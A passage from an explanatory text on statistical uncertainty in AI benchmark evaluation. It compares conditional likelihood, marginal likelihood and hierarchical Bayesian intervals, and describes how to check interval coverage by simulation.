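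A similar search can produce an interval. The evaluator keeps every candidate for which θ̂ lies between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the refits. The resulting interval is 0.87 to 1.15 for the variance, and 0 to 3.6% for the failure rate when 100 trials produce no failures, which is the exact binomial interval. No second level is necessary, because each candidate is tested against simulations from that candidate rather than from the estimate. If the model has other unknown parameters, the evaluator has to estimate them for each candidate, which makes the coverage only approximate.

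### Conditional and marginal likelihood

Some models let the evaluator remove the incidental parameters before fitting. In a Rasch model, the number of items a system solved contains all the information about its ability. Conditional likelihood uses only the probability of each pattern of answers given that total, so the abilities cancel out.

In the two-item test with a true gap of 1, 73% of the systems that solve exactly one item solve the easier one, so the conditional estimate is log(0.73/0.27) = 1. As the number of systems grows, the estimate converges to the true gap, even with only two items. Chen credits Andersen (1970) with this kind of estimator and notes that it exists only for a few special models, such as linear and logistic ones.

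Conditioning on the number solved doesn't work when each item has its own slope, because it then matters which items a system solved. The method therefore can't be used with the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also estimates only the items' difficulties, so the evaluator has to estimate the systems' abilities separately.

Marginal likelihood corrects the bias in slopes. It treats abilities as draws from a population, usually a normal one, and averages the likelihood over that population. The model then estimates the population's mean and spread instead of a separate ability for every system. Treating the task means in the variance example the same way normally gives an estimate of 1 for φ. The estimated spread between tasks still has a bias of order 1/n, but this is negligible with 100 tasks.

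This approach requires an assumption about the shape of the population's distribution. A normal distribution may fit badly if the data contain a cluster of small systems and a cluster of frontier ones. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the institute's work on statistical models, treating question difficulties as random draws gives narrower intervals than simple averages if the model fits well. The approach needs more assumptions but provides some ways to check them.

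### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model also treats abilities or difficulties as draws from a population, and adds a prior distribution for the population's parameters. Its 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, the model and the priors. If the true values come from the prior, these intervals have 95% coverage on average. For one fixed value, coverage can be much lower, as Liu and Yang found for people of unusually low ability.

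Priors that seem equally neutral can give different intervals. In the variance example, flat priors on the task means and on the logarithm of φ give an interval of 0.87 to 1.15, with exactly 95% coverage. Another standard choice, Jeffreys' rule applied to all 101 parameters together, gives 0.71 to 0.91. Its intervals would contain the true variance only about 8% of the time, and adding tasks would lower that percentage further.

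Bayesian models have done well in comparisons on AI evaluation data, but those comparisons measure stability more than coverage. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares Bayesian models with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On a benchmark for AI agents, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled clusters. This stability doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because a strong prior would make even wrong estimates stable.

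*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse. On the software benchmark SWE-bench, the posterior for the variance between agents had a mean of 0.27 and a median of 0.19, indicating a long upper tail that a single best-fitting value would not show. However, the estimated share of variation in results due to particular models doing better on particular tasks was 1% to 11% under the Bayesian model and 40% to 57% under a nonparametric method, a disagreement that resampling within either method would not reveal.

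Bayesian models can also take more computation than a bootstrap. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) adds that evaluators can find it hard to express what they know about a system's performance as a prior.

### Checking coverage directly

An evaluator can test any of these intervals by simulation:

1. Fit the model to the real data.
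2. Choose several settings to simulate from: the fitted values, plausible values around them, and at least one different model that fits about as well.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from each setting, with the same tasks, number of runs and missing scores as the real data.
4. Compute the interval for each data set exactly as for publication, including any rules for excluding systems or picking their best scores.
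5. For each setting, count how often the interval contains the known value, and how often it lies entirely above or below it.

The double bootstrap makes this count only at the fitted values and then uses it to adjust the interval, whereas the check makes the count at several settings and does not change the interval. For each setting, the check takes about 1,000 fits if the interval comes from a formula, or about a million if it is an ordinary bootstrap interval with 1,000 refits.

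The plausible values used to check coverage should include the corrected estimate, or the one from indirect inference, because the original estimate may be biased. In the labour-force simulations, a true coefficient of 1.5 gave estimates around 1.0, many standard errors away. An evaluator who checked the basic interval only near 1.0 would find about 92% coverage and miss the drop to 78% at 1.5.

The best correction depends on how coverage fails. If coverage is too low by the same amount everywhere, as with the basic interval for the variance, calibration can fix it. If the shortfall varies, calibrating at the fitted values may correct too little, and changing the scale or searching over candidates is a better choice. Misses mainly on one side suggest the interval is off centre, while equal misses on both sides mean it is too narrow.

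If the interval fails only under the alternative model, more simulation from the original model won't help. The logarithmic interval for the variance has 95% coverage at every value of φ when run-to-run noise is normal, but coverage drops to about 81% if the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. A double bootstrap that simulates normal noise would still estimate the coverage as 95%. The remedy is to multiply the variance estimate by 5/4, which removes the bias whatever the noise distribution, and to set the interval's width by resampling whole tasks.
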